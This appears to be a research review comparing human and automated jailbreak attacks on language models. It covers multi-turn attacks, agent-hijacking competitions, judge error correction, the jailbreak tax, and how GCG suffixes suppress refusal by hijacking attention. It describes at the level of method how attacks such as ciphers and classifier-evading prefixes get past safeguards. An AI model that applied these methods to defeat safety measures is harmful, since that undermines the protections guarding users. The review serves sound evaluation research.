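The gap between people and automated attacks also varied with the type of harm. Li and colleagues single out harassment and bullying, which was harder for the automated attacks than for people. This category contains only 21 requests, so each one accounts for almost five percentage points of the success rate. One red teamer mentioned a technique that was especially useful for insulting messages, and in such a small category one person's speciality could noticeably raise the human success rate.

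Technical subjects were harder for the red teamers. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used a model that had undergone unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case of biology. The red teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity and struggled to make progress in 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and let them choose which of 43 questions to work on, for 240 hours in total. The red teamers still beat the pooled automated attacks by 25.6 percentage points, or 11 questions, but they succeeded less often than against any of the HarmBench defences. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need some knowledge of the field to extract highly technical information. A team of generalists may therefore underestimate what a specialist could extract from the same model, even if the team beats every automated attack.

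### Separating turns from authorship

Of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests, 91.6% took more than one turn, whereas every automated attack had to succeed with a single message. The human advantage might therefore come from having several turns rather than from having a human write the attack. Li and colleagues suggested restricting red teamers to one turn, which would test this directly. Other researchers have varied the number of turns while keeping the attacker the same, or varied the attacker while keeping the number of turns the same.

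Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues had collected and merged the human-written messages from each one into a single message, using three fixed layouts. They then sent both the original conversations and the merged messages to four models without the special defences. The third column below shows the average success rate across the three layouts. The last column shows the success rate when a conversation counts as successful if any of the layouts worked.

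| | Original conversation | Single message, average layout | Single message, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 71.5% | 78.5% | 89.0% |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 67.0% | 61.6% | 70.6% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 80.1% | 87.7% | 95.9% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 88.5% | 86.4% | 95.5% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, which gives the single message three tries and the conversation one. With one try each, the single message did better on two models and worse on the other two, so splitting the text into turns barely affected the success rate. But in ten of the twelve combinations of model and layout, the single message drew fewer replies with the maximum harm score than the conversation did.

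These experiments only replay attacks that somebody had already found. A red teamer who rewords a message after reading a refusal is using the turns to search for an attack, and the merged message keeps the result. Red teamers may therefore need several turns to find an attack, even if one message is enough to deliver it. In a replay, they also can't adapt to the new model's responses, which probably lowers the figures in the second column.

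*David vs. Goliath* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one AI agent to talk another into breaking its rules, in either a single message or up to three turns. On the hardest tasks, the highest success rate during training was 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three turns. In both cases the attacker converged on short prompts of about 70 tokens, although the single-message version had a larger token budget. The attacker had learned from its failures over a long training period, so it may have had little need to learn within a conversation.

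*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Its benchmark contains 10,389 machine-written conversations of two to six turns. The paper compares these with single messages that another program, ADV-LLM, wrote for the same harmful goals. The conversations' advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

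That figure probably overstates the effect of using several turns. Song and colleagues kept a conversation in the benchmark only if it had worked well on a set of test models, and they describe no such selection for the single messages. Different programs also wrote the conversations and the single messages. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-message rates makes large increases more likely too, since some of those rates will have been low by chance.

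Song and colleagues also compared the machine-written conversations in their benchmark with the human-written ones from Li and colleagues. With one attempt per conversation, the machine-written ones had the higher success rate on all five target models, according to both main judges. On GPT-4.1-mini, for example, the success rates were 75% for machine-written conversations and 40% for human-written ones according to one judge, and 80% and 70% according to the other. But Song and colleagues had used those two judges to select the conversations for their benchmark, and with two newer judges an older dataset had a higher success rate than the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B. The human-written conversations were also at a disadvantage because people had written them for different models and could not adjust them to the new ones.

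*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an automated system that picks attack strategies from a library and carries them out itself, so the comparison between libraries tests only who devised the strategies. The system succeeded on 75% of requests when the library held only strategies that people had developed, and on 78% when it held only strategies that the system had proposed, so their origin made little difference.

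Automated multi-turn attacks also vary greatly. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) re-ran five of them under the same limits. Chain of Attack succeeded on 81.1% of requests to GPT-5 with its original budget and on 45.9% with at most ten messages. The rate fell to 11.3% when three judges also had to agree on each success. Under these rules, Crescendo and XTeaming were the two most successful attacks on all four target models. They are also the only two of the five that generate each message after receiving the model's previous reply, while the others plan their messages in advance.

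Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that conversations help attackers by letting them respond to the target's replies, rather than by letting them send more messages. However, *SEMA* (2026) trains a model to write complete conversations without seeing any replies, and reports higher success rates than the methods it was tested against. If responsiveness is what matters, the human red teamers in Li and colleagues' experiment owed much of their advantage to reading replies and reacting to them, which a machine can also do.

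### Twelve defences and more than 500 participants

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested automated attacks that could adapt. They targeted 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and they raised the success rate above 90% for most of the 12.

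The study used four kinds of attack. The gradient attack was GCG, as originally published. The reinforcement-learning attack revised its prompts in rounds, as PAIR does, and also learned from the results. It ran 32 sessions of up to five rounds for each request. The search attack kept a pool of candidate prompts, used one language model to rewrite the promising ones, and used another to score the results. The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

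One of the 12 defences was circuit breaking, which Li and colleagues tested as RR. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it on 100% of HarmBench requests, whereas Li and colleagues had recorded success rates of 8.3% for six automated attacks combined and 51.7% for people. The studies may differ in the underlying model and in how they scored replies, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the rise from 8.3% to 100% suggests that much of the gap between people and automated attacks in the earlier experiment arose because those automated attacks didn't adapt.

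Nasr and colleagues call current gradient methods unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly in text. They point to the amount of computation and tuning GCG needs, and their judgement is somewhat more credible because Nasr and Carlini are among its inventors. But their experiments barely test the recommendation, because they ran GCG against only one defence, RPO, which adds a protective string to the prompt. GCG succeeded on 96% of requests against RPO, and the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98%.

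### One participant, or all of them

The study directly compares the competition participants with the automated search attack on 29 scenarios in which both tried to hijack an AI agent. The search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The participants collectively succeeded in all 29.

"Collectively" means that a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, so the human result is a best-of-K rate with a large K, while the automated search ran only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues note that the search's results varied a good deal between runs and that several independent runs would probably improve them significantly.

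The gap is smaller when the search is compared with individual participants. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. This comparison is also uneven, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. Still, it suggests that one run of the search was roughly as good as one dedicated participant, and that the participants' overall advantage came largely from their number and variety.

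The pooled figure may still be more relevant to a developer. A public chatbot faces many attackers who share what works, so it matters whether any of them can break it.

The share of submissions that succeed is also a poor measure of human skill. In one scenario, 9.3% of participants' submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, and 23.8% succeeded when a detector called PromptGuard screened the input. The success rate also rose for four of the other five models. PromptGuard only blocks text, so it could hardly have made attacks easier. The increase more likely reflects who took part and how often they submitted. The competition rewarded the shortest successful prompt, so participants who had found a working prompt had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it.

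### Public competitions

Larger competitions have confirmed that almost any AI system can be broken if enough people try. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long event in spring 2025 in which red teamers tried to make AI agents violate their rules. The organiser, Gray Swan (2025), reported 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, about 62,000 successes and $171,800 in prizes. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, nearly 2,000 people took part and every system failed at least once.

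About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded. The models faced an average of about 82,000 attempts each, so any model that wasn't extraordinarily robust would be expected to fail at least once. The fact that every model did is therefore little help in comparing them.

In 2026, Gray Swan published results from a second competition, on indirect prompt injection, in which the attack reaches the agent through material it reads. Participants had to hijack the agent without the user noticing (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks by 464 participants on 13 models, and every model was compromised at least once. The organisers gave the models random names for each participant so that nobody could concentrate on one with a reputation for being weak.

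Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it, so the success rate was 3.2% of the 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. A reader who compared the 12.8% with the 3.4% from 2025 might wrongly conclude that agents had become much easier to attack.

NIST, the US standards agency, describes such competitions as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. They are good for finding new attacks because they give many people with different ideas a reason to keep trying. Neither event ran an automated attack under the same rules, however, so they are less useful for comparing people with automated attacks.

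Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared manual and automated attacks in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, and apparently reached the opposite conclusion to Li and colleagues. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

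In the study by Mulla and colleagues, automation means that a script sent the messages, whether a person or a program wrote them. In 54% of the automated cases, the user had also worked on the challenge by hand. The classification also depended partly on the number of requests. Sessions with more than 1,000 counted as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so users who gave up quickly usually landed in the manual group. People who can write such scripts are probably also more experienced. The study found that successful manual attacks were often about five times faster, and it recommends using people to devise strategies and programs to carry them out.

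### Why human does not mean readable

Most of the automated attacks in Li and colleagues' experiment write readable text. The search and reinforcement-learning attacks that performed so well in Nasr and colleagues' work also write mostly readable text. These trials therefore do not compare readable prompts with unreadable ones.

People do not always write readable prompts either. In Li and colleagues' experiment, one tactic that worked against all four defences was obfuscation, which buries the harmful content among symbols, synonyms or other material. Their example includes unusual characters that resemble ordinary letters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collects 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 use ciphers.

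Attacks counted as human can be partly automated. One of Li and colleagues' red teamers had another language model write supporting text, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that some of their participants used scripts to send large numbers of submissions to the competition.

None of these trials tested people and an optimiser that produces unreadable prompts against the same defence with both free to adapt to it. Li and colleagues ran GCG with default settings, and Nasr and colleagues used GCG only against RPO, which was not part of their human competition.

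## How judges score the replies

Changing the judge can greatly alter an attack's success rate, as happened to Chain of Attack when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. Researchers have no standard judge, and *Position* (2025), a paper on weaknesses in safety evaluation, lists a "fragmented judge ecosystem" among the field's problems. A judge that is better than chance and makes mistakes at the same rate for every attack will still rank the attacks correctly on average, but the ranking can be wrong if the judge makes more mistakes with one kind of prompt than with another.

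### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a program that searches the reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Zou and colleagues used this method with AdvBench. It takes almost no compute, but it counts gibberish, off-topic answers and refusals that use phrases not on its list as successes. The second kind of judge is a classifier, a model trained on labelled replies, such as the version of Llama 2 13B that comes with HarmBench. The third is a general model, such as GPT-4o, with written instructions for scoring, and the fourth is a person.

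Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, describe the weaknesses of the other three kinds of judge. Classifiers need large, carefully prepared datasets and generalise poorly to harms they were not trained on. General models cost more to run, often miss subtle errors and sometimes refuse to assess harmful text. People understand context best, but they are slow and expensive.

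Tan and colleagues scored the same GCG attacks with a rule based on refusal phrases and with GPT-4o. On AdvBench, the phrase rule gave a success rate of 93.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, while GPT-4o gave 62.6%. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. The researchers could not use the phrase rule on GPT-OSS-20B because that model's written reasoning rarely contains the standard refusal phrases.

The choice of judge also affected whether a new attack looked like an improvement. When Tan and colleagues added some randomness to GCG's search, the success rate against Llama 3.2 1B rose from 68.7% to 73.6% under the phrase rule but stayed about the same under GPT-4o. They consider GPT-4o the more realistic judge, which is plausible, but the gap between the two judges doesn't show how often either is right.

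### How judge errors change a success rate

Let α be the true success rate, the estimand that the measured rate is supposed to estimate. A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. A reply can add to the measured rate in two ways. With probability α the attack really succeeds, and the judge then recognises this with probability TPR. With probability 1 − α the attack fails, and the judge then wrongly counts it as a success with probability FPR. Adding the two gives

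expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula for the case of one reply per request. In an invented example, an unreadable and a readable attack each succeed on 20% of 1,000 requests. The judge recognises 90% of each attack's real successes, but its false-positive rate is 20% for the unreadable attack and 4% for the readable one.

| | Unreadable attack | Readable attack |
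|---|---|---|
| **Real successes that the judge counts** | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| **Failures that the judge counts as successes** | 160 of 800 | 32 of 800 |
| **Measured success rate** | 34% | 21% |

The unreadable and readable attacks are equally effective, but the unreadable one seems to work about 60% more often because the judge mistakes more of its failures for successes.

The judge's overall accuracy may not reveal such a problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack succeeds exactly half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected measured success rate is still 46% for the first model, where the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, and 60% for the second, where it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30.

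False positives distort the measured success rate most when an attack rarely works. If α is zero, the expected measured rate equals the FPR, so a judge with an FPR of 0.04 would report 4% for an attack that never succeeds. False positives also accumulate under best-of-K scoring. If the judge's errors were independent, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one of K failed replies would be 1 − (1 − FPR)ᴷ. With an FPR of 0.04, this is 34% for ten replies and 87% for 50. In practice, a judge probably tends to repeat its mistakes on similar replies, which would make the true figures lower, but more scored attempts still give an attack more chances to benefit from an error.

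### Six judges on the same replies

Boreiko and colleagues measured both kinds of error for six judges. They collected 2,000 replies from four open models to all the attacks in their study, using 50 HarmBench requests. Two team members independently labelled each reply without knowing which attack or model had produced it. A reply counted as a success only if it was harmful and relevant to the request. The table gives the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate (the share of real successes that the judge missed, or 1 − TPR). The last column gives the success rate each judge would report for an attack with a true rate of 20%, calculated with the formula above.

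| Judge | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Reported rate if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B, the team's instructions** | 91% | 10% | 6% | 27% |
| **Llama 3 70B, JailbreakBench instructions** | 84% | 3% | 42% | 14% |
| **HarmBench classifier (Llama 2 13B)** | 92% | 4% | 18% | 20% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 91% | 8% | 14% | 24% |
| **LlamaGuard 2 8B** | 89% | 10% | 13% | 25% |
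| **LlamaGuard 7B** | 77% | 8% | 52% | 16% |

The highest and lowest figures in the last column come from the same model with different instructions. Boreiko and colleagues think Llama 3 often couldn't identify what counted as harmful, so their instructions listed the approximate categories. The HarmBench classifier gets the 20% case right only because its false positives and false negatives happen to cancel out. Its estimate would be about 6% if the true rate were 2%, and about 51% if the true rate were 60%.

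These error rates are averages over all the attacks, so they don't show whether any judge did worse on GCG than on PAIR. They also depend on which failures the sample contains, because a plain refusal is easier to recognise than a reply that begins to help and then wanders off. Mei and colleagues had experts review 200 replies. The experts considered 110 of them failures, but the HarmBench classifier had counted 40 of those as successes. This false-positive rate of 36% is nine times the rate Boreiko and colleagues found for the same classifier. However, Mei and colleagues used different replies and a stricter definition of success, which required content that would actually help an attacker.

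The phrase rule did even worse in the expert review, accepting 50% of the failures and only 44% of the real successes. The success rates it produces therefore contain almost no information about how well an attack works.

### Confused replies to unreadable prompts

Judges might make more mistakes with unreadable prompts because these prompts can produce incoherent replies. Mei and colleagues point out that the garbled text in attacks such as GCG can lead the model to write something incoherent that neither refuses the request nor carries it out. They call such cases hallucinated jailbreaks, which include replies that contradict the request, drift to another topic or give invented instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that unreadable suffixes may have higher measured success rates because they cause more false positives. In a related case, the developers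 of Generation Exploitation noticed that their judge accepted replies consisting only of special markers for unknown words or the end of a text, so they filtered those replies out.

Mei and colleagues built a series of automated checks to catch hallucinated jailbreaks. The first stage uses the HarmBench classifier and a second model. Later stages test whether the accepted text is coherent and, depending on the request, whether its facts are right or its code runs. The next table compares success rates for a version of GCG and for PAIR on requests the team wrote or adapted.

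| | Phrase rule | HarmBench classifier | Mei and colleagues' checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vicuna-7B, GCG** | 77% | 58% | 27% |
| **Vicuna-7B, PAIR** | 74% | 50% | 28% |
| **Mistral-7B, GCG** | 70% | 57% | 31% |
| **Mistral-7B, PAIR** | 70% | 47% | 31% |
| **Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG** | 51% | 28% | 9% |
| **Llama-2-7B-Chat, PAIR** | 29% | 12% | 4% |

According to the classifier, GCG beat PAIR by eight points on Vicuna and ten on Mistral. Under the stricter checks, the lead disappeared on both models. One would expect this if GCG caused more of the classifier's false positives. However, PAIR's rates also fell a great deal, and on Llama 2 both attacks lost about two-thirds of the successes the classifier had counted. The stricter checks also made errors. In the expert review, they accepted 10% of the failures and missed 24% of the real successes, and nobody reported those error rates by attack.

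*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes closer to measuring the difference directly. The research team ran five attacks on four open models, collected 6,642 human labels for the replies, and compared the labels with four judges' verdicts. The attacks were plain requests, GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide the search.

In these results, a judge's accuracy didn't depend only on whether the prompt was readable. For replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful reply above a harmless one 64% of the time on standard GCG, its best result, and 48% of the time on GCG-REINFORCE, its worst. Chance is 50%. Both attacks use unreadable suffixes, but only GCG-REINFORCE searches for replies that a judge will accept, so it may end up exploiting a judge's mistakes. Accuracy also varied with the target model. On plain requests,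 the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for Gemma 27B.

These accuracies are low partly because the team labelled only replies that another automated judge had already scored as harmful. Labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have wasted the budget, but many of the remaining replies were hard to judge. A judge that performs at about chance on this sample could still be right about most replies in an ordinary test. Because of this selection, the data also show the selecting judge's precision (the share of replies it scored as harmful that really were), but not its false-positive rate.

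Multiplying the measured success rate by this precision gives a rough correction. In one of the team's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N may try up to 10,000 versions of a request, which gives the judge many chances to count a harmless reply as a success. In this experiment, repeated attempts inflated the success rate more clearly than gibberish did. Judge errors vary by attack, but there still seems to be no table of true-positive and false-positive rates for readable and unreadable prompts, using the same models and requests.

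### Whether the answer is any use

Even when a judge is right that the model complied, the answer may be worthless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) found that existing judges substantially overstated how well jailbreaks worked, mainly because they scored poor answers too highly. The automated judge in their benchmark, *StrongREJECT*, first checks whether the model was willing to answer, then scores the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how persuasive it is. In a test on 1,361 replies, ratings by five people agreed more closely with StrongREJECT's scores than with those of seven earlier automated judges.

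According to Souly and colleagues, the answers are poor because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable. The workshop version of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that a jailbreak can even make it harder to get harmful answers from an "uncensored" model. Such a model has little refusal training to overcome, so the jailbreak makes it less capable without helping the attacker.

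It is hard to measure the quality of harmful answers, because few people can tell whether a weapon design would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, then used jailbreaks to get answers and marked them. They define the jailbreak tax as

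tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy

where the second accuracy counts only replies in which the model attempted an answer. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems right. PAIR had a tax of up to 91% on these, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 8%.

The attacks with the highest taxes on these problems, PAIR and TAP, both write readable prompts. GCG succeeded about as often as TAP but had a much lower tax. Across all eight attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack got an answer and how good the answers were. They also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on problems reworded to sound dangerous. PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of them, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

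*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, from Anthropic, repeats this kind of test with newer models and its 28 jailbreaks. It puts harmless biology questions into each jailbreak and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. GCG suffixes barely reduced accuracy on any of the models. The ciphers reduced it most, largely because weaker models could not decode them.

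The Anthropic team also checked whether strange-looking prompts reduced accuracy more. A prompt's perplexity had no significant relationship with the loss of accuracy, but its length did. The rank correlation between the number of tokens a jailbreak added and the accuracy lost was 0.69, where 1 would mean that longer jailbreaks always lost more accuracy. A short meaningless suffix may therefore reduce accuracy less than a long, readable story.

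These questions were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse them. The GCG suffixes came from an existing collection, and Claude may have ignored them. If so, their small effect on accuracy is weak evidence of what happens when a suffix overcomes a refusal. The results for Boundary Point Jailbreaking are more informative. This attack searches for a prefix to the request that keeps the classifiers guarding the model from blocking the exchange. It got past Anthropic's classifiers in 92–100% of tests on 25 harmful biology requests, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on the harmless questions by about 2%. In a preliminary test with longer tasks, in which the model used tools, nine jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking had a much larger effect than it had on single questions.

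The two studies appear to disagree about whether the tax is smaller for more capable models, but they tested different attacks. Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax stayed high for most attacks from the 8B to the 405B version of Llama 3.1, whereas the Anthropic team found that it shrank as models became more capable. Most of Anthropic's jailbreaks use ciphers, which a better model can decode more reliably, and none relies on another model to rewrite the question, as PAIR and TAP do.

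### When a readable prompt changes the request

Readable prompts can cause false positives of their own by changing what a request means, as the AdvPrompter suffix about online bullying did.

TAP's results on Llama-2-7B-Chat in Mei and colleagues' tests may reflect the same problem. Its success rate was 31% under the phrase rule and 9% under the HarmBench classifier, but none of the replies passed the stricter checks. The readable attack got the model to respond to nearly a third of the requests, but apparently with nothing an attacker could use.

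Telling the attacker model not to change the question doesn't necessarily solve this. Nikolić and colleagues gave TAP that instruction, and the answers it elicited were still much worse than normal. A fictional setting or an emotional appeal around an unchanged question may be enough to distract the target model.

Attacks like PAIR also tend to find the judge's mistakes. PAIR stops once its judge accepts a reply, even if the judge is wrong. If the same judge provides the final score, each of these errors is reported as a success. Standard GCG doesn't have this problem, because its search doesn't use a judge.

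A judge given only the reply cannot check whether it answers the attacker's original request or a changed one. In Boreiko and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3 70B had a false-positive rate of 10% when given only the reply and 3% when also given the request. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that including the request reduces false positives.

### Correcting the rates

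If a judge's error rates are known, the formula for the expected success rate can be solved for the true one:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and have long used it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to AI judges. In the invented example, it gives (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20 for the unreadable attack and (0.212 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) = 0.20 for the readable one, so the false difference disappears. Multiplying by precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, would give 0.18 for both, because it removes false positives but doesn't restore the successes the judge missed.

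The accuracy of the correction depends on the error rates, which have to be estimated from human labels. Suppose people label 50 failures of the unreadable attack and the judge accepted ten of them. The estimated FPR is 0.20, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.33. Even if the TPR is known exactly, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 29%. With 500 labelled failures and the same estimated FPR, the range narrows to about 16–24%.

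*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives a real example of this uncertainty from an evaluation of how models behave in conversation. After each of two conditions was corrected separately, the difference between them could lie anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points. The paper recommends the method only when there are enough labelled replies and they are representative of the replies being scored. For instance, an FPR measured on refusals to plain requests should not be used to correct GCG results. This is why Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each attack and each target model.

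Adding automated judges is a poor substitute for human labels, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several requests on which its four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. When three judges misjudged a reply, the fourth's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

A human audit should randomly sample both the replies the judge accepted and those it rejected, because any successes the judge missed will be among the rejected ones. The labellers should see the original request but not the name of the attack, and they need a definition of success that matches the claim being made. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work, whereas Mei and colleagues wanted to exclude answers that would not work. The broader definition suits a test of whether refusal training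 holds, while the narrower one is better for estimating how much an attacker gains.

Audits need the most labelling when attacks rarely succeed. If an attack works on 2% of requests, people would have to label about 2,500 randomly chosen replies to find 50 real successes. Auditors can reduce this number by labelling a larger share of the replies the judge accepted and weighting the results accordingly, but they still need a sizeable sample of the rejected replies. Even a small error rate among the rejected replies could mean the judge missed more successes than it found.

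## Evidence from inside the models

If unreadable and readable prompts exploit the same weakness, testing a model against one kind also partly tests it against the other, and a fix for one should help against the other. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for a shared weakness by comparing what happens inside the model as it processes each kind of prompt. Success rates can't show whether the weakness is shared, because two attacks can succeed equally often for different reasons.

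### Refusal and harm as directions

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A mechanism called attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In a chat, the prompt ends with a few template tokens that mark where the user's message stops and the reply begins. The model processes these last, and most researchers look for signs of refusal there.

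Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

They calculated r at many layers and template tokens and kept the version with the strongest effect on refusal. Removing r from the activations of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, made them answer harmful requests they normally refused. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

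Arditi and colleagues called r the "refusal direction" but acknowledged that it might represent harm or danger instead. Models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so comparing harmful with harmless requests can't show whether r represents harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's message, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the last template token they grouped by whether the model refused. These groupings give a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

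Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to show that the two do different things. They asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". One reader objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words that express refusal.

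*Harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of the open OLMo models, found that different categories of harm don't share a single harmfulness direction. It also warns that such directions can pick up on vocabulary or sentence structure instead of meaning, so a prompt that lowers the harm signal may simply lack the usual alarming words.

### How a GCG suffix suppresses refusal

Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix on the smallest of their models, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix and with random suffixes of the same length. Random suffixes left the refusal direction strongly active at the last token, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level for harmless requests. The team then looked at the eight attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that contribute most to refusal. These heads normally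 attend to the harmful instruction, but their attention shifted to the adversarial suffix when it was present.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this effect on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each optimised on a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to get nearly 900,000 prompts. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

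Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time in 1,000 successful prompts, to find out which path through the model mattered. The attack almost always failed when they blocked the path to the final template tokens, but only occasionally when they blocked another path. The team also wrote the affirmative opening that GCG optimises for into the reply themselves. Blocking the path to the template tokens still defeated most of the attacks that had worked, which suggests that the suffix does more than supply that opening.

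They also tested the path in the opposite direction. For 300 pairs of failed and successful prompts with the same instruction, they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Together, the two experiments are good causal evidence that a GCG suffix works mainly through the few tokens just before the answer.

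The study measures how far a piece of the prompt controls those tokens with a dominance score. Let v be the total output of attention at the last template token in one layer, and c the part of v that comes from the suffix. The score is

D = (c · v) / (v · v)

If v is (4, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 1), D is 12/16, or 0.75. The scores of all the pieces add up to 1, so the rest of the prompt scores 0.25. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, while the harmful instruction's score became very small. The other text included random characters, historical facts, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak that requires the reply to open cooperatively.

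Suffixes that worked on more instructions also tended to have higher dominance. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, and the trend was similar when the team looked only at prompts the model had refused. Dominance does not fully explain their success, since the scores of failed suffixes varied widely.

The hand-written jailbreak, the only readable attack in this comparison, scored lower than the GCG suffixes, but Ben-Tov and colleagues still describe hand-written jailbreaks as strong hijackers. When they started the GCG search from such text instead of an arbitrary string, the search began with high dominance and usually produced suffixes that worked on more instructions.

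### A shared component in 25 kinds of jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, analysed both kinds of prompt with the same method. They applied 25 types of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes, personas, poems and formatting rules, to 352 harmful requests on four open models. For each type that worked well, they averaged the difference between the activations with and without the jailbreak, and called the result a jailbreak vector.

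Subtracting the vector for one type usually stopped the others as well. The GCG vector stopped all 260 previously successful jailbreaks, of 13 types, on each of two Vicuna models, and all 240 on Qwen1.5 14B. Vectors from readable jailbreaks stopped nearly everything too, whereas subtracting a random vector of the same size left more than half of the attacks working. (GCG had worked too rarely on the fourth model, MPT 7B, to give a vector.)

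Ball and colleagues suggest that the different types of jailbreak may work through a similar internal mechanism, but the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Each vector is the difference between a prompt that the model answers and one that it would probably refuse, so subtracting it is likely to push the model back towards refusal, whatever caused it to comply. Two attacks could cause compliance through different mechanisms and still have vectors that share this component.

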